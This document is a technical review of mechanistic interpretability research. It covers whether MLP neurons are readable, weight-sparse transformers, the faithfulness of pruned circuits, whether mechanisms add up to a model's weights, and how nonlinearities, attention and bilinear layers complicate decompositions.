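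Shone and Dunlap tested the other two objections by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to different layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* uses neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. Neurons chosen by their activations and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained directions.

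### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a theoretical reason why neurons might be readable even though models have far more features than dimensions. Linsefors claims that a typical, well-trained transformer working near full capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

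Linsefors argues that compression is more necessary in the stream than in the neurons, because every layer shares the stream and far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition in both would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. Suppose that each feature uses six neurons and two features have one neuron in common. When the first feature is active, a readout that averages the second feature's neurons gets a sixth of a full signal. This interference arises after the layer's nonlinearity, so the layer cannot remove it.

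The remaining argument is the empirical finding that VPD found fewer live MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. In the four-layer model, all 24 matrices, including attention, had 9,972 live subcomponents in total, while the sizes of the matrices imply roughly 12,000 neurons. This fits Linsefors's view, since one might expect more subcomponents if the MLPs were running many more circuits than they have neurons. But it doesn't establish that view, because VPD's penalties push the number down, and the model performs noticeably worse when run on only the important subcomponents. Several circuits that share a direction can also merge into one subcomponent, as in the ping-pong construction.

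Toy networks show that superposition among neurons is possible. *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames, which computed partly in superposition and partly with neurons that don't rely on it. The repaired compressed-computation network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also used superposition, but only when its loss punished large errors more heavily than squared error does. It is an open question whether ordinary language-model training creates similar pressure toward superposition.

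Models appear to store more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts suggest how this could work without superposition. If each fact uses a combination of neurons for related concepts, every neuron can keep its own meaning, and 100 neurons taken three at a time already give 161,700 combinations.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each token needs to keep the loss from rising more than 2.9%.

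| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In each of these families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still rises, because the total grows much faster than the share falls. A person can't follow an account with 286,000 parts, even if every part has a clear label. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons, but then a method has to choose them, and it can choose the wrong ones.

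inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, the shared expert that runs on every token. With its neurons included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When all the neurons compete in a single ranking, the model needs 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective, but neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead of the router. In those models, inneratom-ai concludes, "much of the cleanness comes from the router's sorting". This may not be true of the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

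testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that results on familiar text say little about the unexpected behaviour that interpretability is supposed to catch. The post suggests asking whether an explanation is "more informative than just reading the prompt". It proposes tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts, tokens that make models malfunction and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Cammarata's own examples show why this matters, since a neuron can have offshoots that ordinary text rarely activates.

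For MLP layers, the evidence now favours trying neurons before training a dictionary. The neurons reproduce the layer exactly, and their strong activations can mostly be described. This approach doesn't apply to attention heads or the residual stream, which have no neurons. Connections between neurons in different layers pass through the residual stream, so they can include interference weights.

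### Training a network to have sparse weights

Limiting the number of nonzero weights during training can give the residual stream meaningful axes. If a neuron reads a single coordinate of the stream, rotating the stream would make it read many, which would require more nonzero weights, so the limit makes some axes better than others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They trained all the models on Python code.

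To find the circuit for a task, they learned a mask that switched off as many neurons, attention channels and stream connections as possible while keeping the task loss below a target. They fixed each switched-off unit at its average activation. Across 20 small tasks, the circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.

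A circuit for nested lists measures depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a longer list would dilute this average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. Longer lists did cause this error, even in the full model, and they also caused it in dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than a low loss on the task.

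With the total number of weights held fixed, models with fewer nonzero weights predict text less well. Larger models ease this trade-off between sparsity and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think the models are too inefficient to ever reach the frontier. They also note that the "bridges" they use to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one amount to sparse autoencoders, so explaining a dense model this way still requires a learned basis.

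Removing weights after training is no substitute for training a network with sparse weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a vision transformer pruned to 70% sparsity needed slightly larger circuits than the dense original, and at 90% the circuits were also slightly less faithful.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that the circuits did not match what the full models were doing.

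One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 units. The nonsense circuit was larger, which is somewhat reassuring, but there was no reason for the full model to contain any mechanism for the nonsense task.

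Some units also changed roles. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly back to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token and still worked, because the remaining units carried almost no signal except at the name. Another unit had positive activations on male names in the original model but negative activations on female names in the pruned one.

The pruned circuits failed most clearly on new inputs. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should predict the pronoun that matches the first name. Drori pruned on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability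 of almost zero. Of 100 pruning runs that differed only in their random starting masks and the order of the data, 77 reached the target loss, and even these could behave completely differently on the new sentences.

Normalisation may partly explain this. Removing most units shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales it back up, so a small contribution can decide the answer. Fixing the scaling at its original values made the circuits much larger. This change improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences in the larger model but worsened it in the smaller one.

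Drori set removed units to zero instead of to their average because this gave smaller circuits, but concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that training with sparse weights is a bad idea. A commenter on the post suspects that recent work on neurons has a similar problem, but hasn't checked. A method that can remove many units at once can choose ones whose effects cancel, leaving a circuit that reaches the right answer in a different way from the full network. This is less likely to affect the 92.2% cut by Tigges and colleagues, who selected neurons by the size of their activations and did not search for a set that gives a good result. It is more likely to affect circuits optimised for a task, whatever basis they use.

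### Reading individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruned circuits by changing one MLP weight at a time in the full model. They set the weight to zero and record where the predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule, as a Python function, for where the weight matters. To test the rule, they restore the weight only at the positions it picks out and compute

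recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss with the weight at zero everywhere)

They also restore the weight only at positions where the rule doesn't apply, and recovery there should be low. Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0002, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only at the other positions leaves a rise of 0.0009, recovery is 0.1. This rule would meet both thresholds, which are at least 0.75 where the rule applies and at most 0.25 elsewhere. A rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that are nearly always true.

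| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models share an architecture and a training set, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to read. Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable short rule. In the dense models almost no weights have one, so readable neurons would not make the connections between them readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim see this as support for decomposing the weights of dense models into learned components.

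## The assumption that mechanisms add up to the weights

APD, SPD and VPD write the trained weights as a sum of components, each meant to be one mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version also requires the components to sum to the weights. This requirement makes sense only if a network's mechanisms combine by addition. People often confuse the question of whether they do with whether a matrix equals a sum of pieces, or whether features are directions.

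### What has to be additive

Every matrix equals a sum of rank-one pieces, so we learn nothing about mechanisms by finding such a sum. VPD adds a remainder, Δ, that makes the sum exact no matter how badly the other pieces fit.

The idea that features are directions, usually called the linear representation hypothesis, concerns activations, not weights. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes it as the most prominent proposal for unifying different interpretability methods, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts it among the core assumptions of the field that nobody has rigorously proved. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes one notable success of the hypothesis. It led to a prediction about models trained on the board game Othello that went against the evidence at the time, and later work by Neel Nanda confirmed the prediction.

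The read and write directions in a weight decomposition are meaningful only if the network represents features as directions. If "French text" had no direction, no rank-one piece could read it.

Some features need a plane rather than a single direction. A vision network could represent a curve of strength m and orientation θ as the point (m cos θ, m sin θ). The dot product with a direction at angle φ is then m cos(θ − φ), so a weak curve at the right angle and a strong curve at the wrong one can give the same value. Real networks may avoid the problem by using several discrete units, like the curve detectors of InceptionV1. In a very preliminary toy model, Anthropic saw networks break up a circle of features in a similar way, though some of this may have been a failure of training.

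Multidimensional features raise the rank of a component, but the components can still add up to the weights. Turning every curve by 30 degrees takes a matrix of rank two, and splitting that matrix into two rank-one pieces would be as arbitrary as splitting the identity. Braun and colleagues therefore allow components of higher rank.

Parameter additivity is the claim that each mechanism has its own vector in parameter space and that these vectors sum to the trained weights. Any weights can be split into vectors that sum to them, so the claim is only meaningful if the vectors also work as mechanisms. The vectors an input needs should give the right output on that input, and adding the others should not make it wrong. The vectors' outputs need not add up. In the three-feature network, the input (1, 1, 0) gives (1, 0, 0) with the first vector alone and (0, 1, 0) with the second alone, but (0.5,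 0.5, 0) with both.

### Two features that share one weight

Anthropic's 2023 note wrote a matrix as the sum of all the connections a network needs, which assumes that mechanisms combine by addition. Olah and colleagues withdraw this assumption in an appendix to their 2025 note on interference weights. They now think that mechanisms often don't combine linearly and that, leaving aside complications about signs, the result is sometimes more like a pointwise maximum, where each weight takes the largest value that any mechanism requires rather than the total.

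In the example, the network must double two features, a and b, but has only one dimension to store them in, so it gives them opposite signs and stores a − b. A single weight w multiplies this number. One ReLU takes the positive part of the result as a, and another takes the negative part as b.

| Input (a, b) | Stored value | Output with w = 2 | Output with w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
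| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 2) | (0, 4) |

A single weight of 2 doubles both features. If doubling a and doubling b were separate mechanisms, each would need a weight of 2. The two weights would sum to 4, and the network would quadruple its inputs. With feature directions of 1 and −1, the formula in the 2023 note gives the same wrong answer, 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4.

Giving each mechanism a weight of 1 would restore the sum, but then neither would produce the full output on its own. Deleting the mechanism for b would halve the output for a.

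This matters for editing a model by subtracting a mechanism. Subtracting the weight of 2 that doubles a leaves zero, so the network loses b as well. It also matters for finding the needed connections. Olah and colleagues considered borrowing from compressed sensing, a set of techniques for recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. Those techniques require the needed connections to map linearly onto the weights.

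### Treating the shared weight as one mechanism

Olah and colleagues anticipate the obvious reply that the network has only one mechanism here. It doubles whatever is in the shared dimension, and two features use it. Ablation supports this view. If someone splits the weight into t and 2 − t, removing either nonzero part changes the output for both features. Both parts are therefore important on every input that contains just one of the features, so a penalty on importance favours keeping the weight in one piece.

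This describes the example well. It also fits Braun and colleagues' view that a layer which only applies a linear map should count as one component, however many features pass through it.

The reply is weaker when mechanisms share only some of their weights, or require different values for the weights they share. Olah and colleagues say this happens when features are not exact opposites, as in their second toy network. Its 128 features form eight blocks, and about a tenth of the possible connections within each block are nonzero. The network therefore needs roughly 200 connections, all passing through 16 dimensions. Treating them all as one mechanism would mean giving up on decomposing the network.

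A smaller case can be worked by hand. Let a and b now be two unit-length feature directions with dot product c, and suppose that the network must double both. Their separate pieces are 2aaᵀ and 2bbᵀ. When the input is a, the sum of the two pieces gives an output of

2 + 2c²

along a. This is 4 when the directions are 180 degrees apart, 3.5 at 150 degrees, 2.5 at 120 degrees and the correct 2 at 90 degrees.

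With two features, the surplus can be removed unless the features are exact opposites, because each piece can read a direction orthogonal to the other feature. For a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.8, 0.6), the read vectors are (1, 1.33) and (0, 1.67). Each has a dot product of 1 with its own feature and 0 with the other. If each piece writes twice its own feature, the two pieces sum exactly to a matrix that doubles every input, and either can be deleted without affecting the other feature. The two mechanisms are therefore separate and add up to the weights. The split becomes artificial, though, when the angle between the features is near 180 degrees. At 179 degrees, each read vector would have to be about 57 times as long as a feature direction and the two pieces would almost cancel, so one shared piece would be a better description.

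When there are more features than dimensions, the read vectors cannot all ignore every feature but their own, and the resulting error in the sum depends on how similar the mechanisms are. For example, a space of 1,000 dimensions might hold 10,000 features in random directions. If the network must double every feature, the surpluses from other features' mechanisms are all positive, and the sum of the mechanisms multiplies a typical feature by about 22 instead of 2. If it must double half of the features and multiply the rest by −2, the surpluses mostly cancel and leave an error of about 0.3.

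So mechanisms that all do the same thing are better described as one shared map, and unrelated mechanisms can simply add up. Cases in between are harder to describe. If each feature needs its own factor between 1.5 and 2.5, the weights could be the sum of a shared map that doubles everything and a small correction for each feature. But then a feature's mechanism no longer has its own vector, because its correction does nothing recognisable without the shared map. The shared map also has rank 1,000, so splitting it into rank-one pieces would add 1,000 to the count on nearly every input.

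The pointwise maximum doesn't describe these cases well either, because it depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the residual stream would change which mechanism has the largest value at each position in the matrix. The doubling example shows that a plain sum can fail, but it doesn't give a general rule to replace the sum.

### Networks built as sums

When SPD was announced, a commenter raised a similar objection, that if superposition means using the same weights for several computations, the components should sum to more than the network's weights. Bushnaq replied that in the known constructions, circuits in superposition do interfere with each other, but each still has its own vector in parameter space, and those vectors sum exactly to the network's weights. Bushnaq had tried and failed to find a general construction without this property.

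Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) published the original construction in *Circuits in Superposition*. It packs many small networks into a large one, on the condition that only a few of them run on any input. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) corrected its error calculations in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, where the weight matrix of a layer is

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T

Here wₜ is the small weight matrix of circuit t. Uₜ recovers the circuit's values from the large network by averaging over the neurons that store them, and Eₜ copies the results onto several neurons in the next layer. A neuron in one circuit shares at most one of its copies with a neuron in any other circuit, which limits how much any two circuits can interfere.

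Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of circuits that fit is about

D² / (z²d²)

for layers of D neurons, circuits of width d and z circuits running at once. With D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 3, that is about 1,100 circuits, compared with 100 if each had its own neurons. The limit grows with the number of weights, not the number of neurons. Bushnaq therefore argues that features can outnumber the dimensions of activation space, but circuits can't outnumber the weights.

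The construction shows that additive mechanisms and superposition are compatible, contrary to the commenter's claim. It is much weaker evidence about trained networks, because its circuits sum to the weights only because the formula adds them together, and training might produce a different solution. Bushnaq and Mendel themselves warn that real networks probably don't work exactly like this.

The construction also assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, which excludes the doubling example, where both circuits need the same weight. Linsefors and Bushnaq say that a more complicated version could do without this assumption, and that similar circuits could reuse some of the same machinery. With reuse, however, errors from similar circuits can add up systematically instead of averaging out. The limit on the number of circuits has a similar gap, because it rests partly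 on the idea that every operation takes some number of bits to specify, and two circuits that do the same thing don't need twice as many bits as one.

There is some evidence that training overlays circuits. Linsefors trained toy networks on squared error and found that they readily overlaid two circuits in the same neurons. Linsefors doesn't regard this as real computation in superposition and thinks squared error is probably the wrong loss for producing it. But if language models do the same, their mechanisms will share weights whether or not this counts as computation in superposition.

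### Can an output matrix be a sum of read-outs?

In the compressed-computation network, SPD split the MLP layer's input matrix into one piece per feature but left the output matrix as a single block of rank 50. The commenter took this as a sign that something was wrong, because if the layer runs many circuits, the output matrix should also split into pieces, each of which writes the result of one circuit back to the residual stream.

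Bushnaq disagreed, arguing that an input matrix can be a sum over circuits, but an output matrix that reads each circuit out separately would be extremely noisy. It is often best to use the output matrix as one linear map for everything. Bushnaq had originally made the same mistake as the commenter, and the output matrix in the 2024 construction is a sum of separate read-outs. Linsefors found that the noise from this matrix stays manageable for one layer but grows too much over several.

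This can happen with the numbers above. Suppose layers of 1,000 neurons hold 1,000 circuits of width 10, with each circuit neuron stored in three network neurons. When one circuit is active, each of its neurons shares a network neuron with about 90 inactive circuits. Each inactive circuit averages over three network neurons, one of which is active, so it reads a third of a full signal. If all 90 write this to the residual stream in unrelated directions, their sum has length √90/3, or about 3.2 times the full signal. If nothing suppressed it, the error would grow by about that factor at every layer, reaching 100 times its original size after four layers.

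Such read-outs are tolerable in an input matrix because a nonlinear function comes straight after it. The ReLU can set the neurons used only by inactive circuits to zero before the error spreads. In the corrected construction, which has no residual stream, a ReLU follows every matrix, and the error in active circuits grows only with the square root of the number of layers.

Bushnaq's explanation is convincing for networks that run more circuits than they have neurons. SPD's result adds little support, since the compressed-computation network was a poor example of such a network. If the explanation is right, additivity is also less useful, because a single output map can be a component in the sum and still be shared by all the circuits. A fact such as "the sky is blue" might then have its own vector in an input matrix but none in the output matrix, whereas Braun and colleagues hoped that one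 vector could contain the whole mechanism.

Noise is also a problem in hand-built networks. In *Rotations in Superposition*, the signal that marks a circuit as active is spread over six pairs of neurons. More copies might reduce the noise, but in a network of that size they would break the rule that limits sharing to one neuron, unless someone found a better way to allocate them.

### What would settle the question in a trained model

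Checking that the pieces sum to the weights can't settle whether the assumption holds, because any set of pieces plus a remainder will pass. It is more useful to examine a piece that has two functions, like the VPD pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues suspected of changing function with the sign of the activation. The doubling example would produce such a piece, but so would VPD accidentally merging two separate circuits, as in the ping-pong construction.

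Trying to split the piece would distinguish the two explanations. If it splits into two pieces that add up to the original, and each can be removed without affecting how the model handles the other's inputs, the mechanisms are additive and VPD had combined them. If every split leaves both parts necessary for both jobs, the jobs share a weight. Many shared weights between jobs that a person would call unrelated would be strong evidence against one vector per mechanism, while shared weights only between similar jobs would fit the reply that a shared weight is one mechanism.

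A broader test is whether the components that explain different inputs still work when combined. Separate weights of 2 for a and b fail this test because they add up to 4. VPD trains for something close to this, but Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations across a whole model.

If VPD failed to find a good additive split of a network's weights, the result would be hard to interpret, because its optimisation might have missed one that exists. One could check by running VPD on networks built so that their circuits sum to the weights. If VPD recovered those circuits but kept failing on trained networks of similar size, even with better optimisation, the failures would be evidence against additivity.

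The commenter expected real models to arrange their features so that interference helps, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found for correlated features in toy networks. Bushnaq replied that interference between circuits can't be helpful in general, and that if it were, this would be fairly strong evidence that superposition is the wrong framework for the model altogether.

At the end of the exchange, the commenter described an MLP layer in a language model that recognises known pairs of adjacent words and writes a particular vector for each, with more pairs than the residual stream has dimensions. Bushnaq's first thought was that SPD should find one component per pair, active only for that pair. If such components could be removed in any combination, that would be good evidence for additivity, because the pairs would have to share dimensions. If each pair instead needed a large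 set of components that it shared with many unrelated pairs, the weights would still be a sum of components, but those components would not be the mechanisms for individual pairs.

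## Nonlinear steps between the directions

A neuron that recognises a pair of adjacent words has to respond to the two words together but to neither alone, which no sum of separate responses to each word can do. So the effects of the pieces on the output may not add up, even when the pieces sum exactly to the weights.

### Two pieces at one neuron

Suppose one piece of an MLP's input matrix adds 1 to a neuron's input when the previous word is "New", and another adds 1 when the current word is "York". The neuron has a threshold of 1.5, so it computes ReLU(total − 1.5).

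| Words present | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| "New" only | 1 | 0 |
| "York" only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0.5 |

If we start with neither word, adding one contribution has no effect, but adding both has an effect of 0.5. If we start with "New York", deleting either contribution removes the whole 0.5, so the two deletions seem to account for a total of 1. Neither method gives shares that add up to the output.

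Describing what the neuron computes requires its threshold and nonlinear function as well as the read directions, write directions and strengths. With a threshold of 0.5, the same two pieces would produce 0.5 for either word alone and 1.5 for both. With a threshold of 2.5, the neuron would never respond.

SwiGLU neurons have another form of this problem because they multiply two read-outs. If one piece supplies the first read-out and another supplies the second, either piece alone produces zero, however strong it is.

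Many connections in a transformer are simpler. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the query, key, value and MLP input matrices read directly from the residual stream. Apart from normalisation, the activation of a piece in these matrices is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier pieces. Connections to the output matrices of the MLP and attention layers are more complicated, because neurons or attention heads come between these matrices and the earlier pieces.

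### Attention and normalisation

An attention score multiplies a query by a key. If a query piece has activation 2, a key piece has activation 3, and the weights connect them with a factor of 1, the pair adds 6 to the score. Deleting either piece removes all 6, and doubling both activations raises the contribution to 24.

The softmax then makes each token's share of the attention depend on the scores of all the others. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens that both have a score of 0, so each gets half the attention. If a third token with a score of 3 is added, it gets about 91% and the other two get about 4.5% each. Their scores and the information the head would copy from them haven't changed, but each now contributes less than a tenth as much as before.

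Normalisation makes each entry of the residual stream depend on the other entries at the same position. A common version divides the vector at each position by the root mean square of its entries, which turns (3, 0) into (1.41, 0). If an earlier layer also adds (0, 4), the result is (0.85, 1.13), so the first entry is smaller even though that layer added nothing to it. Bushnaq and colleagues expect normalisation to be easier to understand than neurons or heads because it has limited expressive power. But it can't always be ignored, as Drori's pruned circuits showed.

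### The dispute over skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues (2021) analysed transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs. For each head, they used two tables of virtual weights, one for attention scores and one for effects on the next token. Combining an entry from each table gives a skip-trigram, such as "if 'princess' came earlier and the current word is 'lost', make 'her' more likely". Another table contains bigrams, which depend only on the current token. Elhage and colleagues described the model as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams that one can read from the weights without running the model, and compared this to understanding a giant linear regression.

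A critic objected that one-layer transformers can do things that no set of skip-trigrams can. The counterexample has only four possible strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters and has to predict the fourth. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D raise the score of T relative to F. The letter Q always adds the same amount q. If the contributions simply add, the right answers require

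a + c + q > 0 and b + d + q > 0

a + d + q < 0 and b + c + q < 0

Adding the first pair shows that a + b + c + d + 2q is positive, but adding the second pair shows that it is negative. So no skip-trigram scores can solve the task.

Two attention heads can solve it, however. In this table, "high" and "low" stand for scores of 100,000 and −100,000.

| Earlier token | Head 1: score | Head 1: raises | Head 2: score | Head 2: raises |
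|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | nothing | high | nothing |
| B | high | nothing | low | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | low | nothing | low | nothing |

The first letter of the string determines which head produces the answer. When the string starts with B, the first head puts all its attention on B and writes nothing, so the answer comes from the second head. When the string starts with A, the heads' roles are reversed. A reader who looked only at the output columns would miss this and wrongly conclude that A and B don't matter and that the two heads cancel each other on C and D.

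The critic suggested that real models might do something similar. For example, a head that promotes related nouns in news articles could switch off in Python code by attending to Python keywords and writing nothing. This example was hypothetical, and no one had found such a head in a trained model.

One of the people behind the 2021 paper replied that skip-trigrams compete for attention, much as proteins compete to bind to a molecule. A protein with a higher affinity can block another, but this doesn't make affinity the wrong concept. They added that the paper had said the heads were independent of one another, not that the skip-trigrams were. A footnote in the paper had mentioned that the softmax depends on every earlier token. Still, they conceded that they had not realised competition could produce this behaviour, and promised to link to the example.

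The tables contain all the weights the model needs, and together with the softmax rule they give its exact output. But the entries are not separate rules whose effects can be added together. Comparing them to the coefficients of a linear regression is therefore misleading, because a regression coefficient keeps its meaning whatever the other inputs are.

They also disagreed about how much an explanation should depend on data. The critic doubted that anyone could understand weights without knowing which inputs the model receives, because the inputs determine which tokens compete. The respondent accepted that data help, but worried more about explanations that hold only on familiar text. A table of affinities, unlike a list of which proteins usually block which, can predict what happens in an unusual mixture of proteins. How much trained models depend on this competition remains unclear. The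 critic reported an early attempt to fit one-layer language models with bigrams and skip-trigrams, which worked somewhat but not very well.

### Influence without a way to compute the output

VPD's circuits, such as the one for "The princess lost", have a similar limitation. Bushnaq and colleagues connected the pieces with arrows in an attribution graph, where the influence of an earlier piece on a later one is

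influence = (∂a₂/∂a₁) × a₁ × g₁

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two pieces, and g₁ is the causal importance of the earlier one. The first two factors use a gradient to estimate the earlier piece's contribution, much like APD's attributions. Multiplying by g₁ leaves out pieces that the network doesn't need on this input.

Suppose a later piece reads the "New York" neuron with a weight of 1. When both words are present, each of the two earlier pieces has an influence of 1, but the later piece's activation is 0.5. When only "New" is present, the piece for "New" has an influence of 0. The graph for "New York" doesn't show this because it omits the threshold.

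Saturated attention causes errors too, as it does in APD. On the string BCQ, the first head gives B nearly all its attention. A small change to B's score makes no difference, so the pieces that set this score have no measurable influence on the output. If someone deleted those pieces and the score fell to 0, the head would split its attention between B and C and start to promote T, the wrong answer.

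Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the model's output from an attribution graph without the original model. The graph leaves out the function that turns earlier activations into later ones, which a computational graph would include. They therefore call their explanations incomplete, though they still find the graphs useful for showing how information flows. For example, the princess circuit shows which pieces are involved and roughly how strongly they affect one another, but the graph alone isn't enough to calculate the probability of "her".

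### How often pieces meet at the same neurons

A full account of an MLP layer could be very long if every piece of its input matrix interacted with every other piece at the neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary estimate of how common these interactions are. For two pieces, they calculated

I = (Σ|uᵢ||u′ᵢ| / Σuᵢ²) × (Σ|ga||g′a′| / Σ(ga)²)

The first factor is a sum over neurons and measures how much the two pieces write to the same neurons. The second is a sum over positions in the text and measures how often both pieces are important and strongly active at once. Here u, g and a are the first piece's write direction, importance and activation, and u′, g′ and a′ are the second piece's. A piece's score with itself is 1.

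The score depends on the order of the two pieces. If their activations are always equal, but the second writes to the same neurons a tenth as strongly as the first, the score is 0.1 in one order and 10 in the other. This makes sense because the stronger piece largely determines whether the neurons respond to the weaker one.

In the first MLP layer, most scores were far below 1. Many of the large scores were between pieces that the grouping algorithm had already put in the same component, or involved a few pieces that interacted with almost everything. The second layer had many more interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a possible sign that VPD decomposed that layer badly.

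They also have a theoretical reason to expect few interactions. If one MLP layer both looks up the Eiffel Tower's city and does arithmetic with months, interactions between the two circuits could produce wrong answers, so training should discourage such interactions.

The results are encouraging but weak evidence that the layers are easy to explain. The score doesn't measure effects on the model's output, as Bushnaq and colleagues note. It can also be too high or too low. Two pieces that both push a ReLU neuron well above its threshold get a high score, even though their effects there simply add. If 30 pieces each push a neuron a twentieth as hard as another piece does, each scores only 0.05 against that piece, but together they push harder than it does.

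### Layers that only multiply

Pearce and colleagues change the network so that its nonlinear steps are easier to analyse. Their bilinear MLP is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU function:

h = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

output = Ph

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, so each hidden unit is the product of two read-outs. To study the layer, one chooses an output direction d, such as the direction of a word in the unembedding matrix. The amount that the layer writes along d is

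dᵀPh = xᵀQx, where Q = the sum over hidden units k of (dᵀP)ₖ wₖvₖᵀ

Here wₖ and vₖ are the two read directions of unit k. Each entry Qᵢⱼ gives the effect of the product xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, replacing Q with the average of Q and its transpose changes nothing. The new Q is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

This holds for every input and requires no data. For example, a layer that outputs x₁x₂ has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, which gives

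x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

With one feature present, the terms cancel at ¼ − ¼ = 0. With both present, they give 1 − 0 = 1.

Effects still don't add in such a layer, but the interactions are all between pairs of inputs, and Q contains every one. A ReLU neuron can involve interactions among any number of inputs at once, so no table of pairs describes it exactly.

In a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, each digit had 512 eigenvectors, but only a few had non-negligible eigenvalues. The top ones looked like strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a few per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. When Pearce and colleagues trained the classifier without added noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. They used these eigenvectors to design a pattern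 of edge pixels that made the model misread digits, which is good evidence that the eigenvectors reflect what the model does.

For language models, Pearce and colleagues took the output directions from sparse autoencoders. One feature in a six-layer model trained on children's stories makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely after "not". It activates only when both a negation and another feature that promotes words such as "bad" are present, and it reverses the prediction. Its two largest eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, so it works much like the x₁x₂ example. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active. They say they cherry-picked this circuit.

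They also tested many features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. With one eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65 on inputs that activated the feature, and with two it exceeded 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.65 means that one eigenvector explains only about 42% of the variance.

How simple the layer looks also depends on the chosen dictionary of output directions, even though the eigenvector formula is exact for any direction. Training an autoencoder for 16 times as long, with the layer's weights unchanged, raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

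### What the change costs

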